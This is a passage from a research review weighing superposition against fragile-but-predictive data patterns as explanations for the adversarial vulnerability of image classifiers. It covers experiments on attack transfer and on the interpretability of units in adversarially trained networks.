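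The last column is hard to reconcile with a strong link between overlap and vulnerability. Widening the layer reduced the average overlap by four fifths but barely improved accuracy under attack. The narrowest network gave about 20% as many correct answers under attack as it did without one, and the widest about 15%. Stevinson and colleagues argue from these figures that a lack of capacity doesn't explain the vulnerability, since widening the layer did improve accuracy on images with ordinary blur or noise. But the figures also suggest that overlap between classes in this layer was not the main reason the networks were easy to fool. Features in earlier layers may overlap too, which this experiment didn't test.

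Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary, because an attack will use whichever weakness requires the smallest change. The linear digit classifiers in the 2013 paper were vulnerable without superposition, since they had no hidden units to mix.

### Patterns that are real but fragile

A rival explanation is that the fragility comes from the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that images contain patterns that predict the correct label but that a small change can reverse. Suppose cat photographs were 0.02 brighter than average at certain pixels, and dog photographs 0.02 darker. Training a network only for accuracy would favor using this pattern, even though people couldn't see it. Darkening those pixels by 0.04 in a cat photograph would then make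 the pattern indicate a dog.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a different label, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They then trained a new network on the altered images with these apparently wrong labels. If the alterations were meaningless, the new network should have learned nothing useful for classifying ordinary images. But when the researchers chose the new labels at random, it classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

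The altered images might have contained a little visible information about their new labels. Ilyas and colleagues therefore ran a stricter version in which every image of one class got the same wrong label, for example "cat" for all dogs. The visible content was now consistently paired with the wrong label, yet the new network still classified 43.7% of ordinary images correctly. This is strong evidence that at least some adversarial changes contain patterns useful for recognising real images.

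The result doesn't rule out superposition. In the formula for interference, the best attack on a feature changes that feature most and changes other features in proportion to their overlaps with it. A network trained on such attacks could therefore learn the real feature too. Gorton and Lewis similarly suggest that the attacks encode interfering combinations of useful circuits.

### What each account predicts about transfer

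If fragile patterns in the data cause fragile outputs, an attack should transfer between any two networks that have learned to use the same pattern, however they represent it. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on images altered to fool one ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images. But Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that didn't transfer, and a network trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary images well. Ilyas and colleagues therefore accept that some adversarial examples don't come from useful patterns.

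If superposition causes fragile outputs, two networks could use the same features and still be vulnerable to different attacks, because different features might overlap in each. This happened in the artificial task, where only 5% of attacks transferred between networks trained on independent evidence. The task contained no fragile patterns to learn, so the result shows that interference alone can make networks vulnerable, but not that it does so with photographs.

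The two explanations are hard to separate in real networks, because the data determine both which patterns are useful and which features tend to occur together. Both explanations fit the 2013 finding that attacks transferred better between networks trained on the same digits. A better test would compare pairs of networks that rely on the same patterns to the same degree but arrange their features differently. If superposition causes the fragility, attacks should transfer less often between these networks than between networks with similar arrangements. If reliance on fragile patterns causes it, the arrangement should make no difference.

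Both causes could also operate together. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the same feature could be robust in a network that represents it at right angles to the directions that matter for a decision, but fragile in one where it overlaps with those directions.

### Units in robust networks

Adversarial training seems to make units easier to interpret. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) started from photographs or random noise and adjusted the pixels to excite one unit in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50. The resulting images usually looked meaningless or much like the starting image when the network was an ordinary one. When it had been adversarially trained, they showed recognisable things such as stripes or red limbs, and the same unit produced the same thing from different starting images. The test photographs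 that excited the unit most also contained those things.

The evidence consists of pictures, without ratings or a comparison with random directions, so it shares some weaknesses with the 2013 experiment on units. The method may also favour robust networks. It follows the slope of a unit's activation with respect to the pixels, and adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to imperceptible changes. The pictures could therefore improve even if the unit responded to the same photographs as before.

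Another experiment by Engstrom and colleagues connects the two 2013 properties more directly. They could change a photograph almost invisibly so that an ordinary network's last hidden layer had nearly the same activations as it did for a completely different photograph. A unit that had seemed to detect dogs could thus be strongly active on an image with no visible dog. With a robust network, they had to make large changes to the image to match the activations closely, and the altered image came to resemble the other photograph. Fragility can therefore limit what we can infer about an image from a unit's activation, whether or not mixed units cause the fragility.

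Under the superposition explanation, robust networks have clearer units because their features overlap less. The explanation based on fragile patterns also predicts clearer units, because adversarial training discourages the network from using patterns that people can't see. Bereska and colleagues found that the number of effective features increased in some robust networks. This fits the second explanation more easily, though a network with enough spare units could represent more features without more overlap.

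### If superposition is rarer than researchers thought

Cammarata (2026) argues that most units that look mixed have grown to cover related things. If that is right, many mixed units aren't evidence of interference that an attacker could exploit. Image classifiers are still as easy to fool, so more of their vulnerability would need another explanation, such as fragile patterns or the sum of many small effects across pixels.

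Stevinson and colleagues argue that superposition is the norm, partly because networks often have more outputs than dimensions. ResNet-18, for example, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers, so the class directions can't all be at right angles. But classes can share properties. Ten yes-or-no properties, such as whether an animal has fur, are enough to distinguish 1,024 classes, and two classes that share most of them will have overlapping directions even if the network represents each property separately. An attack that used this overlap would change properties that are relevant to the answer.

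Superposition also seems to depend on the task. In small transformers that reverse or sort sequences, Bereska and colleagues found no more effective features than dimensions. When they compressed these networks further, superposition did not increase and performance collapsed. They think this is because the features in such tasks are active too often to share dimensions.

Cammarata's improved version of InceptionV1, which has a readable last layer, could be used to test whether mixed units and fragile outputs have a common cause in a real image classifier. If they do, the improved network should be much harder to fool than an equally accurate network with mixed units. If it is just as easy to fool, making units readable is not enough to make a network stable.
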